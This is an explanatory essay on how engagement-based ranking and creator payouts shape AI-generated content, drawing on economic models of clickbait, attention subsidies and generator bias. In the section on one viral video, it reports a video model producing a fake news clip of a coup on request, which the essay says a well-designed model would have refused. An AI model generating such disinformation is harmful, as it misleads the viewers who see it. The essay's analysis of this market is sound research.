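# How engagement-driven markets shape AI-generated content

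## How a market can give AI content a goal that no model was trained for

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video from a written instruction, called a prompt. Many people publish the results on social media and video platforms, which are free to use and earn much of their money from advertising. Each platform's ranking system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. It relies heavily on engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, shares, comments and return visits. Several platforms also pay uploaders roughly in proportion to the viewing they attract. Under these conditions, AI-made content can come to look as if the AI was built to hold attention, even where the developer trained it only to produce what the prompt describes.

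### Who pays whom

Five parties take part in this market. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Google, builds the generator and either charges for it or gives it away. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), the proceedings of a Columbia University workshop, points out that many developers have offered access at little or no cost to win users. A creator prompts the model and uploads the output. The platform shows it to viewers, who mostly give attention rather than money. Advertisers pay the platform for that attention, and the platform passes part of the money to the creator.

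Economists call such a business a two-sided platform because it connects creators, who want an audience, with viewers, who want something to watch. More of either group makes the platform more attractive to the other. Generative AI adds to the supply of content. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), an economic study of rules on disclosing AI use, lists what platforms could gain from generative AI: more content, greater variety, lower barriers for new creators, and more revenue from engagement and advertising.

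YouTube pays creators 55% of the net advertising revenue from ordinary videos. Its short clips, called Shorts, run in a continuous feed with advertisements between them, so YouTube pools the feed's advertising money each month and divides it according to each creator's share of "engaged views". In the company's hypothetical example, 100 million engaged views in one country bring in $100,000, of which $10,000 goes to music licensing. A creator whose clip drew one million of the views is allocated 1% of the remaining $90,000, which is $900, and keeps 45% of it, or $405. YouTube doesn't count views by bots, views of unedited copies of other people's work or views of clips unsuitable for advertisers. Otherwise the payment depends on how many people watched, whether or not they were glad they did.

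Advertisers also pay more for some viewers than for others. Weedon and colleagues cite reported YouTube rates of about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, so a creator in any country has a reason to aim at Americans. Creators with a large following can earn more from sponsorship, commissions on linked products and course sales as well.

Views depend in turn on ranking. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that X, formerly Twitter, has published predicts how likely a user is to take each of 15 actions on a post, from liking and replying to blocking and reporting, and combines the predictions into a weighted score. YouTube describes a broader set of signals, covering whether people choose a video, keep watching it, and enjoy it. Its evidence about viewers includes survey responses as well as watch history. Viewers' satisfaction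 therefore affects a creator's income only indirectly, through how many people YouTube shows the video to.

### One video, from prompt to imitation

In late 2025 a 17-year-old in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, was making videos on his phone with Sora 2, a text-to-video model that OpenAI has since discontinued. Weedon and colleagues report that his motivational clips failed and he moved on to a man turning into a snake, a rain of whales, and lions attacking pedestrians in Paris. A clip of a man putting his head into a futuristic haircutting machine earned about €10, his best payout up to then. In early December he switched to fake breaking news, first about an invented coup attempt in Benin, then in the same format about France. The French video drew more than 12 million views on Facebook and earned him €7. President Emmanuel Macron tried and failed to get Meta, Facebook's owner, to take it down,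 and his public complaint brought it more attention.

Sora generated the clips, and engagement shaped what happened after they were uploaded. Facebook treats AI-made posts like any others and takes likes and shares as a sign that users want more of the same, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about AI content. Viewers' reactions therefore helped determine how many people saw each clip. The results also gave the teenager a reason to drop one format and repeat another. He had reportedly shown little interest in French politics before.

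He then advertised lessons in AI video to his more than 279,000 followers at 7,000 CFA francs (about €10) an hour, and told Agence France-Presse that at least five clients had contacted him within a week. One hour of teaching brought in more than the 12 million views had. Five enquiries are weak evidence that a format spreads, and he had an interest in advertising his success. But the journalist Jason Koebler, who contributed to the Columbia proceedings, has documented a much wider trade in cheap courses on making viral AI content. These courses let people copy a successful format without running the trials that produced it.

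### Four routes from engagement to output

The teenager generated many outputs, published them and kept making the kind that performed best. This is selection by a creator, and it doesn't change the model. Suppose a model writes a dull opening nine times in ten and a gripping one the tenth time. If creators publish only the gripping openings, those are the only ones viewers see. A safety researcher who sampled the model's answers would find mostly dull openings and no sign of an aim to capture attention.

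A prompt can also make engagement a model's goal. A creator or an automated script gives the model the view counts of its earlier posts and asks for a new post that will do better. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed, but its writing changes because the prompt now contains a record of what worked. The model then works towards engagement, but only while the prompt sets that goal.

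Companies can make a similar choice between whole models. A developer trains two versions of a chatbot without using return visits in the training of either. It then runs an A/B test, showing each version to a random group of users, and releases the one whose users return more often. Over many releases, such choices could move a company's models a long way towards whatever brings people back.

Finally, a developer can train a model on engagement directly, either by using clicks, watch time or predictions of them as the training signal, or by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples chosen because they drew a strong response. Only a model trained in one of these ways is an engagement-trained model. If the pressure comes from creators instead, retraining the model won't remove it, because creators will filter the next model's outputs in the same way. Nobody can tell from a feed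 full of gripping AI videos which of these processes produced it.

The market can also affect training itself. Camille François, in an essay in the Columbia proceedings, describes a loop in which developers collect training data from the web, including posts that engagement ranking has already spread widely. New models then learn the conventions of those posts, though no one intended them to. François adds that the size of this effect remains contested.

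The routes open to a company depend partly on whether it can see how viewers responded. Weedon and colleagues distinguish four relationships between the generator and the platform.

| Relation | Examples | How content reaches viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | ChatGPT output posted to Instagram; Midjourney images posted to X | A person makes the item elsewhere, decides whether to post it and uploads it |
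| Tool-integrated platforms | TikTok's AI filters; Instagram's AI stickers | Users create inside the platform and still direct the output |
| Hybrid AI–social platforms | The chatbot Grok inside X; Meta's AI posting tools | Generation and distribution share infrastructure, so output can spread fast |
| AI-native ecosystems | Meta's Vibes feed; Sora-style video apps | AI-made items are the main supply, or an automated part of it |

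OpenAI's model made the coup video, and Meta's platform spread it. When the model and the platform belong to separate companies, the developer does not ordinarily have the viewing records, and the creator does the selecting. In an AI-native feed, one company can own the generator, the ranking system and the record of what every viewer watched, so it could use that record to choose between models or train them. Weedon and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is theoretical. It shows what a company could do but is not evidence that any company does it.

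### Misaligned models and misaligned markets

Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A market can also be misaligned, if it rewards something other than what benefits the people it serves, even when every model in it behaves as intended. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system perfectly aligned with its operator can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. It also describes how information about what a user wants is lost as it passes from the product to the company to the market. A wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics in the ranking system, then daily active users in the company's accounts, then quarterly revenue in the market.

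Sora produced the video the teenager asked for, a fake news report of a coup. The developer is arguably partly at fault, because a well-designed model would have refused the request. But a refusal would not have removed the teenager's incentive to attract viewers, and he would have kept looking for other formats that did.

A market that pays for engagement is more misaligned when engagement is a poorer measure of benefit to users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that engagement can differ from benefit even on a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl. If the bowl held salad, the host should probably refill it, but if it held crisps, the host cannot tell whether the guest would like more or would rather have the bowl out of reach.

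Their model divides the user into a deliberate self and an impulsive self. For each item watched, the deliberate self gets an average value *v* and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item it wants to continue with probability *q*; once it wants to stop, further items bring it nothing. The impulsive self finds each item irresistible with probability *p*, in which case the user watches the next one whatever the deliberate self wants. Under these assumptions, the expected session length is 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*) items, and the expected net benefit is (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *Wp*/(1−*p*).

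With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, for example, the user watches 11 items on average and gains 4 units of benefit. Better content that keeps the deliberate self interested for 13 items instead of 10 lengthens the session to 14 and raises the benefit to 5.5. More compulsive content, with *p* at 0.8, also lengthens the session to 14 but cuts the benefit to 1. A platform that measures only session length records the same improvement in both cases. If *p* reached 0.9, a visit would last 19 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so the deliberate self, which decides whether to open the app, would not open it. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why heavy users suddenly quit. It also implies that return visits are better evidence of benefit than minutes watched.

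Evidence from real feeds fits this mixed picture. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set held the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other held the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones among them lower, by 0.18. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47. The study covered only one platform at one time, and stated preferences are also an imperfect guide. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by stated preference, anger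 fell, but so did the number of tweets from the other political side.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared posts on X with each user's declared values. Posts that clashed with those values were more likely to gain prominence in the algorithmic feed, according to Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*. However, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back. Adding quality measures and survey answers keeps even more of them, so engagement alone is an incomplete guide even to the platform's own commercial interests.

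### The dispute over "AI slop"

In public arguments about this market, people often use the phrase "AI slop", usually as an insult for low-effort AI content made in volume. The phrase has no agreed definition, and the 20 participants in the Columbia workshop disagreed about what it covers and whether it should imply a judgement. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that a strict boundary exists. They instead propose that slop typically looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort than the same result would without AI, and is suited to mass production.

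Kommers and colleagues also defend some AI-generated content. AI can cheaply make things that too few people want for anyone to make by hand, such as a video of a relative performing an elaborate dance. Critics once dismissed Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, but there is now a museum devoted to his work. Weedon and colleagues add political examples. After Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, news organisations used AI-generated presenters to read human journalists' reports, which helped shield the journalists from the government.

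Ordinary users are divided as well. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments from six forums that used the phrase. They coded 305 passages about defects in the content and 68 that expressed enjoyment, some of it guilty. Some creators rejected the label for work that combined AI with much of their own labour. Two of the forums exist largely to discuss AI's failures and alarm about AI, so these counts are weak evidence of how common enjoyment is among viewers at large.

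The definitions of slop also make the market harder to study. Li and Banks define slop partly as content "enabled by platform logics", and Weedon and colleagues describe the usual meaning as content optimised for engagement. If the meaning of the word includes the cause, the claim that engagement-driven markets produce slop is true by definition. To test the claim, researchers need to measure separately how people made the content, how much engagement it drew and whether its viewers were better off.

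## Economic models of creators who compete for engagement

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive user treats the content on a platform as fixed. In practice, creators change what they make when a platform changes what it rewards. Two recent models describe this response, though neither involves AI. The first covers how creators divide their effort between making an item better and making it harder to ignore, and the second covers how a platform divides its viewers' attention between creators and advertisers.

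### A contest between quality and tricks

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies a contest in which each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into it. Quality takes effort and benefits the user. Gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline or an insulting tone, raise engagement but make the user worse off. An item can have a lot of both.

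The creators first choose their content simultaneously, without knowing which user will arrive. A user then arrives with some tolerance for tricks, which the platform can observe. The platform excludes any item that would leave this user worse off than going elsewhere, and recommends the most engaging of the rest. The user watches it if the benefit is at least zero. The creator of the recommended item earns a reward of 1, and every creator bears the cost of production.

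In the simplest version, an item with quality *x* and tricks *y* has these properties:

- engagement = *x* + *y*
- benefit to the user = *x* − *y*/*t* + *a*
- cost to the creator = *x* + *gy*

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, *a* is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and *g* is the cost of a unit of tricks. Creators turn to tricks when each unit of engagement costs less to gain through tricks than through quality. In this version, a unit of tricks adds as much engagement as a unit of quality, so the condition is that *g* is below 1.

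Suppose *t* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.1. If a creator spends 0.6 entirely on quality, the item has an engagement of 0.6 and gives the user a benefit of 1.1. If the creator instead spends the same money on 0.5 of quality and 1 of tricks, engagement rises to 1.5 and the user's benefit falls to zero, which is just enough to keep the user watching.

In equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Creators have to vary their spending unpredictably, because a rival who knew the exact amount could spend slightly more. With two creators, the item with tricks wins 60% of the time and the honest item about 10%.

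Quality and tricks therefore rise together. A creator who adds tricks must also add quality or the user will leave, and higher quality lets the creator add more tricks without losing the user. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that even the best items will carry clickbait headlines or similar tricks. They prove this for the case where all users have the same tolerance for tricks. When tolerances differ, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of user but need not hold across the platform.

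### What the ranking rule changes

The platform could instead rank by quality alone, or recommend at random any item the user will accept. Creators would then make different things. For the example above, the equilibrium formulas give these averages for the item the user watches:

| Ranking rule | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 0.00 |
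| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Random recommendation gives creators no reason to make any effort, yet users do better under it than under engagement ranking. Engagement ranking raises quality, but creators also add tricks that cancel nearly all the benefit to users. This result depends on *a* being positive, meaning that effortless content is better than nothing. If *a* is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either rule. The result also depends on users being alike. In a version of the model based on watch time, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of user in which users do better under engagement ranking than under random recommendation, and others in which they do worse.

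More surprisingly, the average quality watched in the example falls as tricks become more expensive. It is 0.67 when tricks are free, the same as under quality ranking, but 0.56 when *g* is 0.1 and 0.28 when *g* is 0.5. At these prices, tricks are still the cheaper way to raise engagement, so every creator keeps using as many as users will tolerate. As tricks become more expensive, creators spend money on them that would have gone into quality.

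Immorlica and colleagues conclude from this that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. This conclusion is fragile because the result assumes that tricks take less effort than quality. A penalty that pushed *g* above 1 would lead creators in the example to drop tricks, and quality would return to 0.67. A weak penalty on clickbait could therefore do harm where a strong one would help. And when users differ widely in tolerance, quality can be low even if tricks take no effort. With *N* sufficiently distinct kinds of user, the average quality watched can be as low as 1/*N*, compared with two-thirds under quality ranking.

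Differences between users also explain how engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking. An item with enough tricks to attract tolerant users drives the others away, so each creator aims at one group. Creators then invest little because they can win only a small part of the audience. Under quality ranking, one good item can win every user. In Immorlica and colleagues' example, the formulas imply an average engagement of at most about 0.62 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking, a modest loss. The example also requires users with fairly low tolerance, because very tolerant users would watch items full of tricks and keep engagement high. If all users are alike, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, as it does in the table.

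### Evidence from Twitter and from platform experiments

Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction, that quality and tricks rise together, on the tweets that Milli and colleagues collected. They measured tricks by readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favourites (likes). They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
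|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

The correlations are all positive but weak, and all but the last are statistically significant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that readers may have used the anger scale differently. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets than for political or other tweets alone, so part of it probably comes from differences between the two groups.

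The larger problem is that quality is measured by favourites, which are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites, the correlation would be positive even if angry tweets were no better made than calm ones. The data also don't measure what the people who wrote the tweets spent or intended, and they don't bear on the predictions about welfare or the cost of tricks.

Cunningham and colleagues found, from experiments inside platforms, that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. This seems to contradict the model, in which the feed leaves users no better off than if they left. But the experiments change the ranking for only some users, while creators go on producing for the whole platform, so both groups see content made to win engagement. The experiments therefore show which ranking works better on today's content, whereas the model compares the content that creators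 would make under each ranking.

The second conflict is harder to resolve. According to the Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, engagement is negatively related to quality, and the most engaging items are often clickbait, spam or scams. With identical users, the model implies that engagement and quality are positively related. Differences in users' tolerance for tricks could explain some of this gap, since a creator who targets very tolerant users can win with many tricks and little quality. Deception could explain more, since Immorlica and colleagues assume that users can judge an item before they watch it, and misleading headlines prevent that.

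### Attention as a payment to creators

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) focuses on advertising, which Immorlica and colleagues leave out. In its model, a platform can use a viewer's attention to show an advertisement and earn money now, or to show a creator's work, which encourages the creator to make better content and so attracts more attention later.

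Exposure is valuable to creators even if the platform pays them nothing. Chen and colleagues cite a projection that sponsorship will provide 59% of American social media creators' revenue in 2026, compared with 24.4% from platform payouts.

Each creator in the model works on one topic, and the quality of the work is the creator's ability multiplied by effort. Each viewer cares about one topic. Watching any item takes *c* of the viewer's time and attention. An item of quality *q* on the viewer's topic is worth *vq* to them, where *v* is how much they care about quality. Advertisements and items on other topics are worth nothing to them. Viewers can't watch only the good items, but they can leave if the feed as a whole isn't worth the time and attention.

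Suppose first that the platform knows every creator's ability and every viewer's *v*. It gains by showing an item to one more viewer when

*vq* − *c* + *u′*(*X*)*θV* > 0.

The first two terms are the viewer's own gain or loss. The last is the gain to the other viewers, where *u′*(*X*) is the extra effort that a slightly larger audience draws from a creator with an audience of *X*, *θ* is the creator's ability, and *V* is the total value that the creator's on-topic viewers place on a unit of quality. If the last term is large enough, the platform will recommend an item to someone who would rather not see it. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy, because the viewer's wasted time induces more effort from the creator.

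Suppose there are two topics, each with an audience of 1. The value viewers place on quality (*v*) is spread evenly between 2 and 3, the cost of watching (*c*) is 0.5, creators' ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an audience of *X* is worth ln(1+*X*) to a creator. A creator with an ability of 0.29 who reaches a topic's whole audience puts in 0.69 of effort and produces work of quality 0.20. The average viewer gets a benefit of 0.50, which just covers the cost of watching, so the half who value quality less than average are worse off for watching. If the platform showed the work only to the other half, the creator's effort would fall to 0.41 and the quality to 0.12. Even the viewer who values quality most would then get a benefit of only 0.35, less than the cost of watching.

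A creator with a tiny audience makes almost no effort, so the work is not worth anyone's time. The platform therefore gives a creator either a sizeable audience or none, a jump that Chen and colleagues call the attention cliff. In the example, creators with an ability below 0.29 are shown to nobody, and those between 0.29 and 0.40 reach everyone interested in their topic. Above 0.40 the platform begins to show their work to people who care only about the other topic, and above 0.60 it shows the work to everybody. For a creator with an ability of 1, the off-topic viewers lose 0.50 in total, but the extra effort that the larger audience motivates is worth about 1.01 to the viewers who care about the topic.

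The cliff depends on effort rising with audience size, so the model doesn't fit people who post mainly for their friends or who would put in the same work for ten viewers as for ten thousand. Off-topic subsidies also require creators to value attention from people with little interest in their subject. A sponsor who wants a particular kind of customer may pay nothing for that attention.

### Ad-funded and viewer-optimal feeds

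Chen and colleagues compare this platform with an ad-free one that aims only to benefit viewers. If both know everyone's ability and tastes, they make the same recommendations, including the unwanted ones. The ad-funded platform also tries to create as much value for viewers as it can, because it can then show more advertisements before they leave. It adds advertisements until each viewer is only just willing to stay, and so takes all the value that the other platform leaves with viewers. Unwanted recommendations alone therefore don't show that advertising has distorted a feed.

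Once creators' ability and viewers' tastes are private, the ad-funded platform's recommendations differ from those of the viewer-optimal platform. The ad-funded platform can no longer fit the number of advertisements to each viewer. In the cases that Chen and colleagues solve, it sets a level that the least keen viewer will accept, so it earns nothing from the extra value that keener viewers get from good content. It therefore values every viewer as if they were the least keen, while the viewer-optimal platform uses the average. As a result, the ad-funded platform gives creators less exposure, and topics with small audiences are more likely to disappear.

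In the example, the ad-funded platform shows only creators with an ability above 0.68 and makes off-topic recommendations for those above 0.75. For the viewer-optimal platform, these thresholds are 0.64 and 0.70. The viewer-optimal platform therefore makes more recommendations that some viewers don't want, because it puts a higher value on the quality those recommendations encourage. Both entry thresholds are far above the 0.29 that applied when nothing was hidden from the platform. Most of that rise comes from the difficulty of motivating creators whose ability the platform can't see, and the need to sell advertising adds only a little.

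### Exposure or cash

Platforms can reward creators with money as well as exposure. Exposure uses attention that the platform could have sold to advertisers, so the better choice depends on whether that attention is worth more to the creator or to advertisers. Suppose a thousand extra off-topic views would bring a creator $3 in sponsorship, and the platform could sell the same attention to advertisers for $2. Rewarding the creator with views costs the platform $2 in lost advertising, while an equivalent payment would cost $3. If the advertising price rises to $4, the platform does better to sell the attention, pay the creator $3 and keep $1.

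Each additional view is usually worth less to a creator who already has many. Chen and colleagues find that when this is true, there is a single cutoff in ability. Creators below the cutoff receive only exposure, while for those above it, exposure stops growing and any further reward comes in cash. When it isn't true, a platform may switch back and forth between exposure and cash as ability rises.

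Higher advertising returns can therefore reduce the recommendations viewers dislike. As attention becomes more valuable to advertisers, the platform uses less of it for off-topic exposure and pays its leading creators in cash instead. Policies that make advertising less profitable, such as limits on targeting or taxes on advertising, could make recommendations less relevant.

The result depends on the platform being able to pay creators. In the version without cash, the advertising price multiplies the platform's whole profit, so it has no effect on what the platform recommends. When the platform shows fewer off-topic videos, it fills the freed time with advertisements, which are worth just as little to the viewer in this model. Viewers therefore gain only if the cash leads creators to make better content.

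Real payment schemes also differ from the model's, in which the platform pays creators for reaching a set level of quality. On YouTube, creators earn more money by getting more exposure, so money can't simply replace exposure.

### From the models to real platforms

Chen and colleagues assume that the platform can observe quality, and that creators can win attention only by improving it. They justify the first assumption by noting that platforms test content on small groups of viewers and infer its quality from engagement. But in Immorlica and colleagues' model, tricks raise engagement too, so a platform that used engagement to decide who deserved a subsidy could end up subsidising tricks. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by quality is an ideal, because platforms often can't observe quality directly, but suggest that occasional user feedback might serve as a rough substitute.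 *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), another model of competing creators, also treats quality as measurable, though it acknowledges that real assessments are noisy and that recommendations themselves heavily influence them.

Neither model estimates how large these effects are on any actual platform. Chen and colleagues use no platform data, and an off-topic video in someone's feed might be an attention subsidy, a test of the viewer's tastes or a mistake. They also model the platform as a monopoly. Competition might limit how much unwanted content viewers would accept, but the model can't show by how much.

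The models are also of limited use for predicting the effects of a sudden increase in the supply of content. Immorlica and colleagues fix the number of creators and let each make one item. In Chen and colleagues' main model, each hour of viewing places the same burden on the viewer, however many hours came before it, so increasing the number of creators on every topic by the same proportion does not change who gets recommended. In a numerical example where that burden rises steadily with viewing time, increasing the number of creators by half reduces the share who receive any exposure from 50% to 37.5%, and the average viewer spends no more time on content.

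## Economic models of what changes when content costs almost nothing to make

Immorlica and colleagues model a contest in which each creator makes a single item. A creator with a generative AI model can make fifty versions of that item in an afternoon and publish only the best. Low costs also bring in people who would never have made the item by hand, and their uploads reflect patterns typical of the AI's output. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the effect of choosing the best of many versions. Economists have modelled the effect of the new creators in several ways, with conflicting results.

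### The best of many drafts

Suppose the engagement a creator's drafts would attract follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the creator can tell which draft would attract the most. On average, the most engaging of 10 drafts lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the most engaging of 50 about 2.25.

Choosing the most engaging draft also shifts any trait correlated with engagement. If accuracy has a correlation of −0.2 with engagement, the chosen draft's expected accuracy is −0.2 times its expected engagement, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. Picking the best of 50 therefore lowers expected accuracy by about 0.45 standard deviations, although no individual draft has become less accurate. With a correlation of +0.2, the same choice would raise it by the same amount.

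The price of a draft determines how many a creator makes. Suppose one standard deviation of engagement is worth $100. The tenth draft adds about $5.40 to the expected value of the best draft and the eleventh adds about $4.80, so a creator who pays $5 a draft stops at ten. At 75 cents a draft, the creator makes about 50. The expected loss of accuracy grows from 0.31 to 0.45 standard deviations, a modest change for such a large fall in price. Even the best of 1,000 drafts would lose only about 0.65 standard deviations.

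These figures are illustrative, and the −0.2 is not an estimate from any platform. They also assume that the drafts are independent, but drafts from one prompt tend to resemble each other. If they shared half their variance, the best of 50 would gain about 1.6 standard deviations instead of 2.25. A creator who has to guess which draft will do well gains even less.

### A generator with habits of its own

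Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform on which every creator can use the same free generator. The items are all variations on one subject, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, which can differ in breed, pose and style. Three distributions describe the market:

- *p* is how viewers' preferences divide among the variations (creators' own tastes divide in the same way)
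- *g* is how the generator's output divides among them
- *q* is how the content that ends up on the platform divides among them

Each creator can work by hand, which costs *c* and produces the kind of item they like, or use the generator, which is free and returns a random draw from *g*. Creators can also leave, but none do, because a free draw always earns something.

Viewers engage only with the kind of item they prefer. Total engagement with one kind is *p*^*α* × *q*^(1−*α*), where *α* lies between 0 and 1. Extra items raise engagement by less and less, since viewers have limited time. Dividing by *q* gives the revenue from each item, before the platform takes its cut:

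(*p*/*q*)^*α*

An item therefore earns more when its kind is scarce relative to demand.

If two niches are equally popular, *α* = 0.5, and everyone uses a generator that makes 80% of its items for the first niche, total engagement is √(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.95, compared with 1 if content matched demand. An item in the first niche gets √(0.5/0.8), or 0.79, while one in the second gets twice as much, √(0.5/0.2), or 1.58.

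That premium may still be too small to attract human work. In Chaimanowong's numerical version, the platform keeps 85% of the revenue, and a handmade item costs 0.15 to make, which is what a creator earned from each item before AI arrived. In the neglected niche, a handmade item would earn its maker 0.15 × 1.58, or 0.24, leaving 0.09 after costs. A free draw from the generator earns 0.14 on average, so everyone uses the generator, and half the viewers get only a fifth of the content. Creators only broke even before AI, so they are better off now and have no reason to change. The platform loses 5% of its revenue.

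### Why some mismatch always remains

Some scarcity has to persist, because creators make items by hand only where scarcity raises earnings by enough to cover the cost. If content matched demand exactly, every item would earn the same, so a free draw from the generator would earn as much as a handmade item. Creators would all switch to the generator, and content would follow *g* again. The exception is a generator whose output already matches demand perfectly, which Chaimanowong argues is impossible for a generator trained on a finite number of examples.

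Human creators have more opportunity when the generator favors one niche more heavily. If it made 90% of its items for the first niche, an item in the second would be valuable enough for some creators to make by hand, and the formulas imply that their work would raise that niche's share of content from 10% to about 14%.

### A bonus for items that earn well

Chaimanowong assumes that a platform can't recognise AI content, and so can't pay specifically for handmade work, and proposes a bonus for any item whose earnings pass a threshold. If the threshold lies between what items earn in the two niches, a creator who works by hand in the neglected niche is sure to get the bonus, while a free draw from the 80/20 generator gets it only one time in five. A bonus of about 0.07 is then enough to make the two options equally attractive.

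As handmade items enter the neglected niche, earnings there fall, and the platform has to pay more to attract the next creator. Raising the niche's share from 20% to 25% takes a bonus of about 0.10 per item. Of every 100 items on the platform, 25 then receive the bonus, but only about six of those are handmade, and the rest are AI items that are in the niche by chance. The platform's revenue rises by 0.015, from 0.806 to 0.821, but the bonuses cost it 0.024.

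The bonus pays for itself when the generator matches demand less well, because there is more lost engagement to recover and free draws win the bonus less often. The formulas give these results, where a perfect match would earn the platform 0.85:

| Generator's output | Neglected niche's share of content, no bonus | Share with the best bonus | Platform profit, no bonus | Profit with the best bonus |
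|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 14% | 28% | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| 85/15 | 15% | 27% | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| 80/20 | 20% | 27% | 0.806 | 0.797 |

The gains depend heavily on the platform's 85% cut. If the platform kept 45%, as YouTube does on ordinary videos, and creators had again just broken even before AI, every bonus would lose the platform money in all three cases under the same formulas. The platform would receive less of the recovered engagement and would have to cover a larger production cost.

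Chaimanowong also simulated ten generations of AI, each trained on the content the previous one left on the platform. Viewers' tastes formed two clusters. Without a bonus, the content drifted into the gap between the clusters, where few viewers' tastes lay. With the most profitable of the bonuses tried, the platform earned about 8% more over the ten periods than without a bonus. The simulation assumed that the platform kept 90% of revenue, an assumption that again favours the bonus.

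Like Chen and colleagues' attention subsidy, the bonus could end up rewarding clickbait.

### Payment for training data

The effect of paying creators depends on what the payment is for. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models platforms such as Shutterstock, where customers can buy a creator's picture or prompt a generator trained on creators' pictures. The model has two creators, one of whom makes better work than the other.

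If the platform pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator stays only if she sells enough pictures, and if she leaves, she takes her data with her. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough to protect her sales. Once it has to pay the creators a share of the generator's revenue, that payment is enough to keep her, so the platform raises the price of creators' pictures. Her customers turn to AI, and she remains only as a supplier of data. Both creators earn more than they would without the payment, but customers are worse off.

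Chaimanowong's bonus works differently because a creator receives it only by publishing a new item that attracts viewers. Luo and colleagues' result also relies on the platform setting prices for customers, which a free, ad-funded feed can't do.

### Can creators steer the generator?

Chaimanowong assumes that creators can't aim the generator at the neglected niche without effort. If they could, they would move there until both niches paid the same, and the mismatch would disappear. He defends the assumption by noting that all the items are already responses to the same prompt. A creator could write a more detailed prompt, but at some point that takes work, and nobody in the model knows *p* or *g*.

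This defence is weaker when creators can make many drafts at almost no cost. Ten draws from the 80/20 generator include at least one item for the neglected niche 89% of the time. A creator who knows which niche is short of content can steer their output by choosing that item to publish. The assumption is safest when creators can't tell which niche is short of content, or when sorting the drafts takes longer than it is worth.

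*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) lets creators steer the generator partially. They can make its less likely outputs more common, but they can't change the order, so the kind of item that was originally most likely always remains at least as likely as the second. In the example of two equally popular niches, creators could turn 80/20 into 50/50 and remove the mismatch. If the neglected niche were the more popular one, they still couldn't raise its share above 50%.

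Even so, competition produces less variety than would be best. Suppose two creators each make one item, choosing between a kind worth 3 and a kind worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same kind. A creator with no competitor would always make the more valuable kind. With two creators, each makes it four-fifths of the time in equilibrium, where both kinds have an expected payoff of 1.8. Total value would be highest if each made it only three-fifths of the time. They make it more often than that because a creator who duplicates the more valuable item still collects half its value, although the second copy adds nothing. The average total value is 3.6 in equilibrium, compared with 3.8 at three-fifths and 3 if both always made the more valuable kind. Competition therefore recovers most of the value that homogenization would lose, and Raghavan proves that adding creators increases variety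 further.

Raghavan tested these ideas by having language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if no other player gives it. Switching models changed the answers far more than rewording the prompt, which had little effect. This suggests that real creators have limited control over a generator's output, but can escape some of the sameness by using a different generator. It also means that a generator with lower average quality can attract users if its output is unusual.

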